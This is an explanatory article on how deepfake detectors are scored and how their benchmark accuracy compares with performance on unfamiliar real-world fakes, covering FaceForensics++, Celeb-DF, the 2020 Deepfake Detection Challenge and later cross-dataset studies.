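# Deepfake detection accuracy on benchmarks and in real-world conditions

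## How detectors are scored, and the first video benchmarks (2019)

A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording generated or altered with machine learning so that it passes for real. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) trace the word to a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who shared face-swapped videos in 2017. A deepfake detector is a program that gives a piece of media a score for how likely it is to be fake. Researchers usually build one by training a neural network on a dataset of items they know to be real or fake. They then test it on held-back items from the same dataset (an in-dataset test) or on a different dataset (a cross-dataset test). Results above 95 percent are common on in-dataset tests. The same detectors usually do worse on cross-dataset tests, and some have done no better than chance.

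The early datasets consist mostly of faces. In a face swap, one person's face replaces another's. In reenactment, the person stays the same but their expressions change, so a newsreader can appear to say words they never spoke. The model or tool that produces a fake is called its generator.

### From a video to a score

Most video detectors analyze individual frames. A typical one, described in *Unlocking the Hidden Potential of CLIP in Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (Yermakov, Cech and Matas, 2025), takes 32 evenly spaced frames from a video, finds the largest face in each, aligns it to a standard position, widens the box around it by a factor of 1.3, and crops and resizes the result to 256 by 256 pixels. A neural network scores each crop between 0 and 1, and the video's score is the mean of the 32 scores. Most of these steps come from *DeepfakeBench* (2023), a shared test suite that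 prepares videos the same way for every detector. Other detectors take the whole sequence of frames as a single input. *SynthForensics* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic videos of people, includes both types of detector.

Cropping frames to the face makes detection much more accurate. In *FaceForensics++*, Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) trained the same network once on whole frames and once on face crops. On lightly compressed video, it labelled 74.8 percent of frames correctly with whole frames and 95.7 percent with face crops. But a detector that needs face crops can't score a clip when the face finder fails. Yermakov and colleagues excluded 296 of the 5,000 clips in one of their test sets for this reason.

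### Accuracy, AUC and the other measures

In a hypothetical test of eight videos, a detector gives the four fakes scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four real videos 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Someone must then choose a threshold, the score above which a video is labeled fake. At a threshold of 0.65, the detector flags three fakes and no real videos. Its accuracy, the share of videos it labels correctly, is seven out of eight, or 87.5 percent. Its recall, the share of fakes it flags, is 75 percent, and its precision, the share of flagged videos that are fake, is 100 percent. At a threshold of 0.35, the detector flags all four fakes and one real video, so recall rises to 100 percent and precision falls to 80 percent. Accuracy is the same at both thresholds, though the difference between them might matter a good deal to a newsroom or a court.

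The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures detector performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random fake gets a higher score than a random real item, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The eight videos form 16 pairs of one fake and one real video, and the fake scores higher in 15 of them, giving an AUC of 0.94. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If all eight scores were divided by ten, it would still be 0.94, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector would flag nothing and its accuracy would be 50 percent. A high AUC therefore means that a good threshold exists for that test set, but not that users can identify it in advance for unlabelled media.

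The equal error rate (EER), common in work on fake speech, has the same weakness. It is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent. In the example, at any threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, the detector flags one real video in four and misses one fake in four, so the EER is 25 percent. *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for testing speech detectors, reports accuracy at one fixed threshold instead. It argues that the EER overstates performance because it uses a new threshold for each test set, which a detector in service cannot do.

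Log loss treats the scores as probabilities. It is the average of −ln p over all items, where p is the probability the detector gives to the correct label, and lower is better. The fake with a score of 0.9 adds 0.105 to the sum. The fake at 0.4 adds 0.916, as does the real video at 0.6, since its correct label also got only 0.4. The average over the eight videos is 0.40, while always answering 0.5 gives 0.693. Confident mistakes raise log loss sharply. If the fourth fake had scored 0.01 instead of 0.4, the log loss would be 0.86, worse than answering 0.5 every time, but accuracy at the 0.65 threshold would not change.

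Published figures also depend on whether detectors are scored on frames or on whole videos. *Face2Parts* (2026), which presents a deepfake detector for faces, reports both a frame-level and a video-level AUC. The video-level AUC uses the average score of each video's frames, which tends to smooth out stray errors, so the two numbers are not interchangeable.

### Why the share of fakes matters

Test sets often contain about as many fakes as real items, or more. Ordinary video traffic does not, and precision is the measure that suffers. Suppose that a detector faces 1,000 fakes and 1,000 real videos, with a recall of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent. It flags 900 fakes and 50 real videos, and its precision is 900/950, or 94.7 percent. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, the paper behind Facebook's 2020 detection contest,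 correct such a figure with a weighted precision:

wP = TP / (TP + αFP)

TP is the number of fakes flagged (true positives) and FP is the number of real videos flagged (false positives). The factor α is the number of real videos per fake in actual traffic, divided by the same ratio in the test set. If actual traffic has 100 times as many real videos per fake as the example's test set, α is 100 and the 50 false alarms count as 5,000. Precision then drops to 900/5,900, or 15.3 percent, so more than five in six flags would be wrong.

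The detector's recall, false alarm rate and AUC are unchanged. Its accuracy has risen from 92.5 to 95.0 percent because most of the videos are now real, and it is slightly better at classifying real videos than fake ones. A program that labelled everything "real" would reach 99.0 percent. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to 0.9 percent to bring precision back to one half.

A factor of 100 may well be too low. Dolhansky and colleagues think fakes could make up less than one in a million of the videos on a platform. At one in a million, the detector in the example would be right about once in 56,000 flags. The objection is much weaker where prevalence, the share of fakes among everything a detector checks, is higher, such as when experts have already picked out suspicious clips. Ho and colleagues therefore want precision reported together with the prevalence it assumes.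 If one call in a hundred is an attack, a defence that stops 90 percent of fraudulent calls and lets 99 percent of legitimate ones through has a precision of only 47.6 percent.

### FaceForensics++

The first large video benchmark came from a group at the Technical University of Munich, the University Federico II of Naples and the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. Rössler and colleagues collected 1,000 YouTube clips, largely of newsreaders, interviews and video blogs. They kept only clips with a nearly front-facing, unobstructed face, because their manipulation methods failed or left strong flaws on anything else. They then ran four methods over the clips and obtained 4,000 fake videos with more than 1.8 million manipulated frames:

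- FaceSwap fits a 3D face model to the source face and renders it onto the target.
- DeepFakes, the method from the online forums, trains two networks that share an encoder (the part that compresses a face into a short code) but have a separate decoder for each person. Decoding one person's code with the other person's decoder swaps the faces.
- Face2Face tracks a 3D model of each face and transfers the expressions from one to the other.
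- NeuralTextures learns the appearance of the target person's face and re-renders it with new expressions. In this dataset it alters only the region of the mouth.

The first and third of these use classical computer graphics without machine learning, so the dataset covers more than what is usually called a "deepfake". Each video exists in three versions: raw, lightly compressed (visually almost lossless) and heavily compressed. The compressed versions simulate what social networks do to uploads. Compression and resizing weaken the traces that detectors rely on. This effect is called laundering, even when it is unintentional.

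The best detector in the study was XceptionNet, a general image-recognition network. The team retrained it on frames from 720 of the original clips and their manipulated versions. They also tested 204 people, mostly computer science students. Each person saw 60 still images, half of them real, for two, four or six seconds each. Both sets of results are percentages of frames labelled correctly.

| Frames | XceptionNet, raw | XceptionNet, light | XceptionNet, heavy | People, raw | People, light | People, heavy |
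|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFakes | 99.3 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 77.6 | 78.2 | 73.2 |
| Face2Face | 99.2 | 97.7 | 88.1 | 49.6 | 50.2 | 43.9 |
| FaceSwap | 98.4 | 96.8 | 87.4 | 76.1 | 74.8 | 64.3 |
| NeuralTextures | 98.6 | 92.2 | 78.1 | 32.3 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| Real | 99.6 | 95.4 | 75.3 | 78.2 | 75.4 | 62.1 |
| Overall | 99.26 | 95.73 | 81.00 | 68.69 | 66.57 | 58.73 |

XceptionNet wrongly flagged fewer than one real frame in 200 on raw video, but one in four under heavy compression. Compression hurt an older technique far more. That technique feeds hand-designed statistics of neighbouring pixels, borrowed from steganalysis (the search for hidden messages in images), to a simple classifier. Its accuracy fell from 97.63 percent on raw video to 70.97 percent after light compression and 55.98 percent after heavy compression, the last of which is below the human figure. The amount of training data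 also mattered, especially for poor-quality video. With only ten training videos, XceptionNet reached 92.8 percent accuracy on raw footage but 60.6 percent on heavily compressed footage.

People did badly on the two reenactment methods and mistook about two thirds of the NeuralTextures frames for real ones. The comparison with the network is somewhat unfair, because people had a short introduction and a few seconds per picture, without motion or sound, while the network had trained on hundreds of thousands of frames from the same four methods. The study does show that a detector trained on a method can pick up traces that a person glancing at a still will miss.

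XceptionNet and human observers both scored somewhat higher in an earlier preprint by Rössler and colleagues, which covered three manipulation methods and not yet NeuralTextures. XceptionNet scored 99.41, 97.53 and 85.49 percent, and the 143 observers scored about 72, 71 and 61 percent.

The team also set up a test with hidden labels. It manipulated some of 1,000 further videos, put them all through unknown combinations of resizing and compression, and picked one difficult frame from each by eye. Anyone could submit labels for the 1,000 images, at most once every two weeks, and a server returned the score. XceptionNet, in the version trained on heavily compressed video, scored 70.1 percent. The same version scored 81.0 percent on heavily compressed frames from the main dataset, which is the fair comparison. Both sets used the same four manipulation methods, so new generators cannot explain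 the 11-point drop. (The preprint's 78.3 percent comes from a smaller set of 700 images, and from whichever version of the network did best on it.)

Most of XceptionNet's errors were on real images, of which it labelled only 52.4 percent correctly. Some of these errors came from the set-up, because the program answered "fake" by default whenever it failed to track a face. The published scores fit a test set of 500 real and 500 manipulated images, which means that the network caught 88 percent of the fakes and flagged 48 percent of the real images. With α at 100, those rates give a precision of under 2 percent. This estimate is pessimistic because the images were deliberately hard, but it is far from 99.26 percent accuracy.

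Later entrants did much better. An entry called RobustForensics had reached 90.2 percent by 30 June 2020, according to FaceForensics Benchmark's *Results for RobustForensics* (2020), and the best total on the public leaderboard, FaceForensics Benchmark, is 97.3 percent, with 99.2 percent of real images correct. Reprocessed images can evidently be detected, but the 1,000 images have stayed the same for years, and teams that see their score after each attempt can adapt to them. A lower-ranked entry recognises at least 95 percent of the fakes from every method but only 6.6 percent of the real images, for a total of 51.4 percent.

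### Celeb-DF

Many of the fakes in these first datasets had obvious flaws. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Celeb-DF*, pointed to blurred faces, visible seams, mismatched skin colour and remnants of the original face, and argued that success on such videos might mean little for the more polished ones in circulation. They modified the standard face-swap method to reduce these flaws. They raised the resolution of the synthesized face from the usual 64 or 128 pixels a side to 256. To match skin tones, they varied the colours during training and applied a colour transfer afterwards. They hid the edges with a larger synthesized area and a smoother mask, and reduced flicker by filtering the positions of the facial landmarks over time. The resulting dataset has 590 real videos, from YouTube interviews with 59 celebrities, and 5,639 fakes, with an average length of about 13 seconds.

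Li and colleagues then tested 13 existing detectors or variants on Celeb-DF and earlier datasets. They used the detectors as published, without retraining, and computed the AUC over frames. The table shows results for five of the 13 and the average for all 13. The FaceForensics++ results cover only its DeepFakes portion. DFD is a Google dataset of 3,068 fakes made with consenting participants, and the DFDC preview is the first release of data for the 2020 challenge.

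| Detector | FaceForensics++ | DFD | DFDC preview | Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet, trained on light compression | 0.997 | 0.859 | 0.722 | 0.653 |
| XceptionNet, trained on heavy compression | 0.955 | 0.658 | 0.697 | 0.655 |
| DSP-FWA | 0.930 | 0.811 | 0.755 | 0.646 |
| FWA | 0.801 | 0.743 | 0.727 | 0.569 |
| Meso4 | 0.847 | 0.760 | 0.753 | 0.548 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.823 | 0.682 | 0.647 | 0.569 |

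No detector scored above 0.655 on Celeb-DF. The XceptionNet variant trained on raw video scored 0.482, slightly worse than guessing, although it had scored 0.997 on FaceForensics++.

For XceptionNet, which had been trained on FaceForensics++, the fakes in Celeb-DF were both better and from an unfamiliar dataset. The other three detectors in the table help to separate these two effects. Their developers had trained them on their own collections, so FaceForensics++ was also unfamiliar, yet these detectors did far better on it than on Celeb-DF. The quality of the fakes must therefore account for a good part of the difference. This is especially plausible for FWA and its successor DSP-FWA, because they detect the traces left by stretching a low-resolution face to fit a head, and a sharper synthesized face reduces those traces.

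Recompression lowered some detectors' scores further. DSP-FWA fell from 0.646 on the original Celeb-DF files to 0.577 after light compression and 0.472 after heavy compression, while the XceptionNet variant trained on heavily compressed video fell only to 0.594.

Celeb-DF became a standard cross-dataset test, and detectors' scores on it have since risen substantially. Yermakov and colleagues reached a video-level AUC of 0.966 in 2025. But all of its fakes come from a single face-swap method. *Celeb-DF++* (2025), from the same group, calls the original insufficient for judging how well a detector generalizes and extends it to 22 methods, including reenactment and talking faces.

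## The Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2020 and its 65 percent figure

The researchers who built Celeb-DF made all its fakes themselves. Facebook, now called Meta, came closer to real conditions with the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest with $1 million in prizes that was decided on hidden videos, half of them from the internet. Facebook announced it in September 2019 with Microsoft, the Partnership on AI (a nonprofit coalition) and several universities. The contest ran from December 2019 to March 2020 on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. According to Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), 2,114 participants submitted 35,109 models. People mostly remember the contest for the best detector's score of 65 percent. This figure is probably not an accuracy, although it is remembered as one, and it averages the winner's very different results on two halves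 of the test.

### The dataset and the rules

Facebook filmed 3,426 paid actors who had agreed to let it manipulate their faces. They spoke in ordinary indoor and outdoor settings, without professional lighting or make-up. Because time and computing power were limited, only 960 of them ended up in the dataset. Dolhansky and colleagues, who built the dataset, define a deepfake narrowly, as a video in which a deep neural network has swapped a face. Most of the fakes were made with the shared-encoder method that FaceForensics++ calls DeepFakes, because most public deepfakes were made that way. The rest come from several newer neural methods and from one that simply warps one face onto another. Some clips have a swapped voice, but a voice swap did not make a clip a fake under the rules.

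| Set | Clips | Share of fakes | Distorted clips | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 119,154 | 84% | none | 486 actors |
| Public test | 4,000 | 50% | about 79% | 214 other actors |
| Hidden test | 10,000 | 50% | about 79% | half from 260 further actors, half from the internet |

Contestants could not see the clips in the public test set during the contest. Only their models' scores on it were public, on a leaderboard, so they could submit a model, check its score and adjust. They got no such feedback on the hidden set. For that set, they handed in their code and Facebook ran it on all 10,000 clips, with a limit of 90 hours on a single graphics processor.

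The distortions imitated what happens to videos online and what someone might do to fool a detector. Facebook blurred clips, added noise, changed the brightness, frame rate or resolution, or compressed them further. It laid moving text, shapes, images or other people's faces over about 30 percent of clips. The hidden set added filters that contestants had not seen, including a dog mask and a crown of flowers. The flower crown was the hardest overlay for the models, although it covers only part of the forehead. The dog mask, which hides the nose and mouth, was one of the easier ones. Facebook also tried to trick the models. It put the logos of YouTube deepfake channels on real videos only, to expose models that had learned from YouTube, and it included make-up tutorials and paintings.

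The challenge ranked entries by log loss. Dolhansky and colleagues chose it over their weighted precision measure, which can be extremely small and somewhat noisy, because they only needed to compare entries with one another. About 40 percent of the submissions scored worse on the hidden set than a program that gives every video a 0.5 probability of being fake.

### The winners

Selim Seferbekov, a machine learning engineer at Mapbox, took first place with a log loss of 0.42798. His model had been fourth on the public leaderboard. The next four teams, WM, NTechLab, Eighteen Years Old and The Medics, had been 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th. On the hidden set, the log losses of first and tenth place differed by only 0.024.

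Seferbekov was not first in the preliminary standings either. Facebook disqualified the top two entries because of the outside data they had used, according to Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent 'Deepfake Detection Challenge' Winner* (2020). The leading team, All Faces Are Real, had collected faces from YouTube videos whose licence allows commercial use. The contest rules permitted free outside data that teams disclosed on the forum, but Facebook also wanted permission from the individuals shown, which the team could not get. The 65 percent is therefore the best result among eligible entries, and at least two disqualified entries had scored higher.

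All five winning teams combined several image-recognition networks already trained on ordinary photographs, mostly from the EfficientNet family. Seferbekov's model takes 32 frames from a video, crops the faces and passes them to seven such networks. Several teams hid parts of the faces during training so that a network could not depend on any one region. Others blended real and fake faces and trained the network to estimate the proportions. None of the top entries used traditional forensic clues such as the noise pattern of a camera's sensor. Meta AI concluded that such clues either don't help with this task or were not widely used among the entrants.

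### What the 65 percent measures

Facebook summarized the contest with two figures, 82.56 percent for the best model on the public set and 65.18 percent for the winner on the hidden set. Meta AI now calls both figures accuracy on its results page. On the challenge's own site, Facebook AI calls them "average precision, a common accuracy measure for computer vision tasks", and Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020) uses the same wording. Average precision differs from accuracy because it is precision averaged over all levels of recall. Synced also reported the 65.18 as average precision two days after the announcement, so that may well have been the original description.

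There is a simpler explanation. The winner's log loss was 0.42798, and

exp(−0.42798) = 0.6518

which is the headline figure to the last digit. Reversing the sign of a log loss and taking the exponential gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct labels, that is, the nth root of their product over n videos. The public figure fits as well. A result of 82.56 percent corresponds to a log loss of 0.1916, and the best public score at the end of the contest was 0.19, according to AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021). Facebook does not derive the figures this way on any of these pages, so this is an inference from arithmetic, but a chance match to four digits is unlikely.

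A geometric mean of probabilities can be far from the share of videos judged correctly. The hypothetical detector in the previous section had a log loss of 0.40, which converts to a geometric mean of 67 percent, about the same as the contest winner's. But at a threshold of 0.65, it labelled seven of the eight videos correctly, or 87.5 percent.

Seferbekov's winning model shows a similar gap. Trabelsi, Pic and Dugelay, in *Improving Deepfake Detection by Mixing Top Solutions of the DFDC*, reran the five winning models on the 5,000 actor clips of the hidden set, which Facebook later released. Seferbekov's model had a log loss of 0.1957, which converts to 82.2 percent, but its accuracy was 92.68 percent. The other four were between 90.86 and 93.90 percent accurate.

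This makes it hard to read the 65.18 as an accuracy. If the winner labelled 92.68 percent of the actor clips and 65.18 percent of all the clips correctly, it got only 37.7 percent of the internet clips right, which would be well below chance if about half of them were fake. The figure does not fit well as an average precision either. The best models reached 0.753 on the internet clips alone, and the winner should hardly score ten points lower on the whole set, half of which was much easier.

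The unclear label has led to several misreadings. Kahn (2020), in *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes*, took the figure as the share of videos judged correctly. Ars Technica's *Deepfakes aren’t very good—nor are the tools to detect them* treated it as recall, reporting that the best detector would catch only about two thirds of deepfakes. Neowin's *Facebook announces the results of its Deepfake Detection Challenge* also credited the winner with the 82.56 percent, which was a different model's score. Trabelsi and colleagues treat the 65 percent as the accuracy on internet videos alone, even in the paper that reports their rerun.

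The two headline figures belong to different models, so the difference between them does not measure how much any one detector's score fell. The public score of the winner, Seferbekov, must lie between the best one and that of any team ranked below him. One such contestant, ryanwongsa, reports in *Deepfake Detection Challenge* finishing 12th on the public leaderboard with a log loss of 0.24397. On the percentage scale, Seferbekov's score therefore fell from somewhere between 78.4 and 82.6 to 65.2.

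### Actor videos and internet videos

Dolhansky and colleagues also give the log loss for each half of the hidden set.

| Team | Public rank | Whole hidden set | Actor half | Internet half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.4279 | 0.1983 | 0.6605 |
| WM | 37 | 0.4284 | 0.1787 | 0.6805 |
| NTechLab | 6 | 0.4345 | 0.1703 | 0.7039 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.4347 | 0.1882 | 0.6831 |
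| The Medics | 17 | 0.4371 | 0.2157 | 0.6621 |

The same conversion turns the winner's two scores into 82.0 percent on actor clips and 51.7 percent on internet clips. Always answering 0.5 would give 50 percent. The actor figure is within the range of the model's public score, so new actors and new filters lowered the score little or not at all, and the drop came from the internet clips. Only the internet clips could test the models on unfamiliar generators, because every generation method in the actor half was also in the training data. But the internet clips also differed in camera, subject and compression history, and it is impossible to tell from the scores how much each difference contributed to the drop.

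*Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021) matched 4,945 hidden clips from the actor half with records of the actors' age, gender and apparent skin tone, and found that all five winning models performed worse on clips of darker-skinned actors. NTechLab's model did best on the matched clips overall, as it does in the actor column of the table.

On the internet half, NTechLab came last of the five, with a log loss worse than that of a program that always answers 0.5. But its model had higher precision on the internet clips than the winner's at all three levels of recall that Dolhansky and colleagues report. The difference was only 0.0001 at the lowest level, but at the middle level NTechLab's precision was 0.824 against 0.761. Its poor log loss was probably due to overconfidence, which log loss penalizes heavily. A detector that is always 90 percent confident and right about 70 percent of videos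 has a log loss of 0.76, which is worse than guessing. If it made the same decisions with only 70 percent confidence, its log loss would be 0.61. Seferbekov seems to have won partly because his model made less confident predictions on unfamiliar material.

Trabelsi and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran the winning models on 1,000 real and 1,000 manipulated videos from FaceForensics++. Seferbekov's model had a log loss of 0.6802, close to the value for guessing, but still labelled 75.24 percent of the videos correctly. NTechLab's model had a log loss of 0.7035, almost the same as on the internet clips, and an accuracy of 70.60 percent. The exception was Eighteen Years Old's model, with an accuracy of 92.04 percent. That team published its code as RobustForensics, a name shared by a strong entry on the FaceForensics++ leaderboard, so it may already have been familiar with that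 dataset. To avoid a possible bias, Trabelsi and colleagues left the model out when they combined the winners. Their best combination of the other four reached 84.48 percent.

Overconfidence does not affect the AUC. The best AUC on the internet half was 0.734, clearly better than chance, even though the log losses were similar to those from guessing. If about half of the internet clips were fake, the winner probably labelled at least 50 percent of them correctly, and probably no more than about 73 percent, since accuracy on a balanced set rarely exceeds the AUC. Combined with the 92.68 percent accuracy on actor clips, this gives roughly 71 to 83 percent on the whole hidden set. Outsiders cannot check this estimate because Facebook never released the internet clips.

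### Generalization or an unsolved problem

Facebook staff described this result in two ways. Dolhansky and colleagues called deepfake detection unsolved, but they also concluded that a model trained only on the challenge's data can generalize to real deepfakes. They cited the AUC of 0.734 and said that models that scored better on actor clips tended to score better on internet clips. Meta AI emphasized that detection was "still very much an unsolved problem" and that no participant had reached 70 percent accuracy on the hidden set. If the 65.18 is a converted log loss, the 70 percent claim is probably wrong as worded, because the winner's real accuracy was likely above 70 percent.

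The AUC is evidence that some detection performance carried over from actor clips to internet clips. The correlation between scores on the two kinds of video is weaker evidence than it seems. It covers thousands of submissions, many no better than random, so it mostly shows that working detectors beat broken ones on both. Among the five winners, the order was nearly reversed, and the two teams with the worst scores on actor clips had the best scores on internet clips. A developer choosing between good detectors would have learned little from their scores on actor clips.

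A detector with an AUC of 0.734 also can't work unattended. At a threshold that caught 90 percent of the internet fakes, the winning model's precision was 53.9 percent, hardly better than flagging everything. At a threshold strict enough to catch only one fake in ten, 98 percent of its flags were right. Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, told Kahn that even an imperfect system could deter less skilled posters and take some work off human reviewers. But the test had a far higher share of fakes than ordinary traffic. With 100 times as many real videos per fake, the 98 percent would drop to about 33 percent. Reviewers would then see two false alarms for every fake caught, and the model would still miss nine fakes in ten.

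## Detectors on fakes from unfamiliar sources, 2020 to 2026

### The AI Index charts

The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, charted deepfake detection in its 2021, 2022 and 2023 editions. The charts use different datasets and measures, so they do not form one trend line, although together they appear to show detectors getting very good and then suddenly worse.

The 2021 AI Index reports that the best log loss in the Deepfake Detection Challenge fell by around 0.5 over the contest, to 0.19. It must therefore have started near 0.69, the score for giving every video a 50% chance of being fake.

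Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) has two charts on deepfake detection. One shows that accuracy on FaceForensics++, averaged over its four manipulation methods, rose from 69.9 percent in 2012 to 97.7 percent in 2021. The dataset only appeared in 2019, so the early values come from older techniques that researchers later ran on it. The 69.9 percent is probably from the steganalysis technique, which scored 70.97 percent after light compression in the original FaceForensics++ study. The other chart shows AUC on Celeb-DF, where the top score in 2021 was 0.769. The 2023 edition charted Celeb-DF again, with data from a 2022 study, according to Baselight's *DeepFake Detection (AI Index, 2023)*.

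The challenge and FaceForensics++ scores are in-dataset. The 0.769 on Celeb-DF is almost certainly cross-dataset, because detectors trained on Celeb-DF do far better on it. *Low-rank Orthogonal Subspace Intervention for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SPSL, a detector from 2021, has an AUC on Celeb-DF of 0.996 after training on Celeb-DF and 0.765 after training on FaceForensics++. These scores suggest that Celeb-DF is challenging mainly for detectors trained on other datasets, whereas Stanford HAI took the 20-point gap between its two charts as a sign that Celeb-DF is the more challenging dataset.

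### Why detectors fail on a new dataset

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on labelled examples. Any consistent difference between the real and fake examples can reduce those errors, even if it isn't a trace of manipulation. The fakes may share a seam around the pasted face, a texture left by one generator or an extra round of compression, and the network tends to rely on whichever is easiest to pick up. Held-back clips from the same dataset share that feature, so the detector performs well on them. In another dataset, the seams may be smoother and the generator new, and the real videos may be the ones with extra compression. The detector then gives low scores to fakes and high scores to some real videos, and the AUC falls towards 0.5.

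Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused this failure in *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes*. They trained an image detector on real cats and generated dogs, then tested it on real dogs and generated cats. The detector's performance dropped sharply because it had largely learned to tell cats from dogs.

Face datasets rarely contain such a crude shortcut. FaceForensics++ allows a fairly clean test of how the generator affects detection, because its four manipulation methods start from the same 1,000 clips. A detector can train on one method and be tested on another without any change of camera or compression. In results that Wang and colleagues compiled, an EfficientNet trained only on the DeepFakes method had an AUC of 0.999 on that method. Changing only the manipulation method lowered its AUC to 0.683 on Face2Face, 0.657 on NeuralTextures and 0.452, below chance, on FaceSwap.

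New datasets usually contain different footage as well. XceptionNet, trained on lightly compressed FaceForensics++ videos, has a frame-level AUC of 0.737 on Celeb-DF and 0.708 on the DFDC test clips, according to the same compilation. In the original Celeb-DF study, the network scored 0.653 on Celeb-DF. Differences in training and data preparation can evidently change a detector's cross-dataset AUC by about 0.08, even when its design stays the same.

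### Three remedies

One remedy, the 2022 method of self-blended images, changes the training examples and needs no generator. It takes a real face, makes two slightly different copies, for instance by changing the colour or sharpness, and blends one into the other through a mask. The result, labelled as fake, has a seam and a mismatch between the two regions but no trace of a particular generator. The person and background match those in the real example, so the network can't use them to tell the two apart. The method works well when a fake contains a pasted face with a detectable edge. It is less reliable on newer face-swap methods, with an average AUC of 0.766 across eight of them.

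Another remedy is to build the detector on a large pretrained encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Two such encoders are CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, and DINOv3, which learned from images alone. Developers train only a small part of the encoder, which limits how far the detector can adapt to the quirks of one dataset.

CLIP's features have a drawback, though. Wang and colleagues found that they mostly describe things like identity and background, and that 32 of 1,024 directions account for over 75 percent of the variation. Their detector, SeLop, learns 32 directions to remove in each of the last 12 layers. If the columns of a matrix Q are these directions, each feature vector x becomes

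x − QQᵀx

This step raised the frame-level AUC from 0.763 to 0.901 on Celeb-DF and from 0.742 to 0.853 on the DFDC clips. A classifier using only the removed part scored 0.544 on Celeb-DF, so that part held little evidence of forgery.

The most direct remedy is more varied training data. *LOGER* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combined five models and drew its training images from a pool of about 700,000 taken from several public datasets. A DINOv3 model trained on only the 1,000 official images of a 2026 detection contest had an AUC of 0.560 on the contest's validation set. Adding 20,000 images from the pool raised its AUC to 0.771. A change to the loss function then added 0.017, and training on artificially degraded images added another 0.058.

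The table gives published video-level AUCs. All the detectors except LOGER were trained on FaceForensics++ or, for self-blended images, on its real videos.

| Detector | Main remedy | Celeb-DF | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-blended images (2022) | Artificial fakes | 0.932 | 0.724 |
| Effort (2025) | CLIP | 0.956 | 0.843 |
| Forensics Adapter (2025) | CLIP | 0.957 | 0.872 |
| GenD (2026) | DINOv3 | 0.922 | 0.847 |
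| SeLop (2026) | CLIP | 0.948 | 0.877 |
| LOGER (2026) | Varied data, DINOv3 and a CLIP-like encoder | (0.959) | 0.903 |

LOGER's Celeb-DF score is in brackets because its training pool included Celeb-DF. Its DFDC score is a cross-dataset result and the best in the table. DFDC separates the detectors much better than Celeb-DF, where self-blended images had already reached 0.932 in 2022. The DFDC scores cover only the challenge's actor clips.

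These scores come from different papers that prepared videos differently. In *Paired Geometric Supervision for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, Collins, Li and colleagues (2026) removed much of that variation by running six published detectors through one pipeline on FaceForensics++ and 17 datasets not used to train them. The strongest, a DINOv3 version of GenD, had a mean AUC of 0.987 on FaceForensics++ and 0.916 on the other 17. Effort dropped from 0.940 to 0.880 and Forensics Adapter from 0.955 to 0.872. A new detector by Collins and colleagues scored 0.994 and 0.928.

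The gap has narrowed from more than 25 points for XceptionNet to about seven for the best detectors. Scores are still below average on some datasets. On DeepSpeak v2, which contains faces reenacted to match speech, the new detector had the best result in the comparison, at only 0.844.

### The 2026 benchmark audit

Better cross-dataset scores could mean that detectors have learned general signs of forgery, or that the test sets are easy to separate in some other way. Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined this in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* with a deliberately simple detector. They took general-purpose encoders that had never been trained to detect deepfakes and froze all their weights. For each item, they averaged the features from one layer and gave them to a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. They trained only the classifier's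 weights and threshold, using labelled real and fake items.

The video test used AIGVDBench, which contains more than 440,000 videos from 31 generators. The classifier was trained on real videos and on fakes from one generator, Open-Sora. Its average AUC across the generators was 0.8851, compared with 0.8982 for Effort, the best specialist detector in the benchmark's paper. The simple classifier beat eight of the ten leading specialist detectors. Its results varied widely by generator, from 1.0 on Open-Sora to 0.696 on Luma, 0.660 on Pika and 0.630 on Wan.

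For faces, the classifier was trained on Celeb-DF and tested on the 22 manipulation methods of Celeb-DF++, where it scored 0.7972. Effort again scored highest among the published detectors, at 0.830, well ahead of XceptionNet, the next best, at 0.723. Celeb-DF++ is harder than the original, and even the best specialist detector trained on Celeb-DF was much less accurate when the manipulation methods changed.

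Pagon and colleagues also looked for what makes a generator easy to detect. They described each group of items by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features and measured the Fréchet distance between groups:

d = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁) + tr(Σ₂) − 2 tr[(Σ₁Σ₂)^½]

For each test generator, they subtracted its distance to the nearest group of training fakes from its distance to the real training items. A large difference means that the generator's output resembles fakes the classifier has already seen. Fakes from these generators tended to be easier to detect. The rank correlation between this difference and detection scores reached 0.94 for video, 0.73 for faces and 0.78 for speech, in each case at the most favourable layer. A benchmark with dozens of generators may therefore contain far fewer independent tests.

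Pagon and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores largely reflect a general grasp of images, video or speech, and that a specialist detector's small lead is not evidence of forensic skill. The second conclusion is well supported, because a lead of 0.013 over a linear classifier is weak evidence for an elaborate design. Their proposal to run such a classifier on every new benchmark is sensible and would take little work.

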